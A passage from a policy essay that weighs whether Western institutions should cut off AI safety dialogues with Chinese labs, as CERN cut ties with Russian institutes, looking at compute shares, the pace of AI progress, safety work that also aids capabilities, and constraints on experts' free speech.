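China also has a larger role in AI than Russia had in particle physics. In 2020 Russian institutes accounted for about 9 per cent of CERN's users. The UN panel estimates that China has roughly 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 75 per cent for the United States, Tanner and colleagues report. More importantly, other institutes took over the Russian teams' work at CERN after the break, but nobody else could take over Chinese laboratories' responsibility for making their AI systems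 safe. Those laboratories would keep building powerful systems whether or not Western institutions talked to them.

AI also changes much faster than a particle detector. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 25 to 300 in the 33 months CERN took to finish cutting ties with Russia. A government that stopped talking to its rival for that long would return knowing very little about the rival's current systems. The speed is also a reason to end technical cooperation faster than CERN did, since two more years of shared work could give a rival far more in AI than in physics.

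Safety work can itself give a rival technical help. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it works, which ordinary developers also need to do. Shared testing can help developers too. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. The public can use a good test for dangerous abilities to learn what to worry about, but a developer can also use it to learn which abilities to improve. Institutions therefore need to check what an exchange would give a rival, even when it is labelled "safety".

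Experts may also be unable to speak independently of their employers. A Russian Pugwash Committee post from 29 March 2022 opens, "The conflict between Russia and Ukraine continues, leading to human casualties". Russia's law against "fake news" about the army was already in force, so foreign readers could not tell whether the neutral wording reflected the committee's opinion or its fear of prosecution.

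Participants from authoritarian states in AI dialogues may face similar limits on what they can say. If Chinese scientists sign a statement on red lines, their government probably tolerates it, but the government may not agree with it, and the scientists may not have been free to sign a stronger one. These limits make such statements less informative than they look. They matter less in private discussions, where a participant can explain a technical problem without criticising anyone, and hardly at all for accident reports, which are supposed to come from the government.

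Not all of the reasons for breaking with Russian institutions carry over to AI. Concern about military use is stronger, because advanced AI is much closer to weapons than particle physics is. Cutting ties is less useful as a form of pressure, because the United States already presses China through chip restrictions and Beijing would concede little to resume safety talks. The concern that engagement endorses a state's actions or makes it look respectable mainly counts against public events with official hosts.

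Whether solidarity is a reason to stop depends on whether the attacked country also takes part. CERN's experiments include Ukrainians, but a dialogue between Americans and Chinese usually includes no one from a country that either has attacked. Where the victim does take part, as Ukraine does at the UN, organisers should ask what it wants before deciding whether to stop. Ukraine supported the UN's AI panel even with a Russian member, and put its objection to him on the record.
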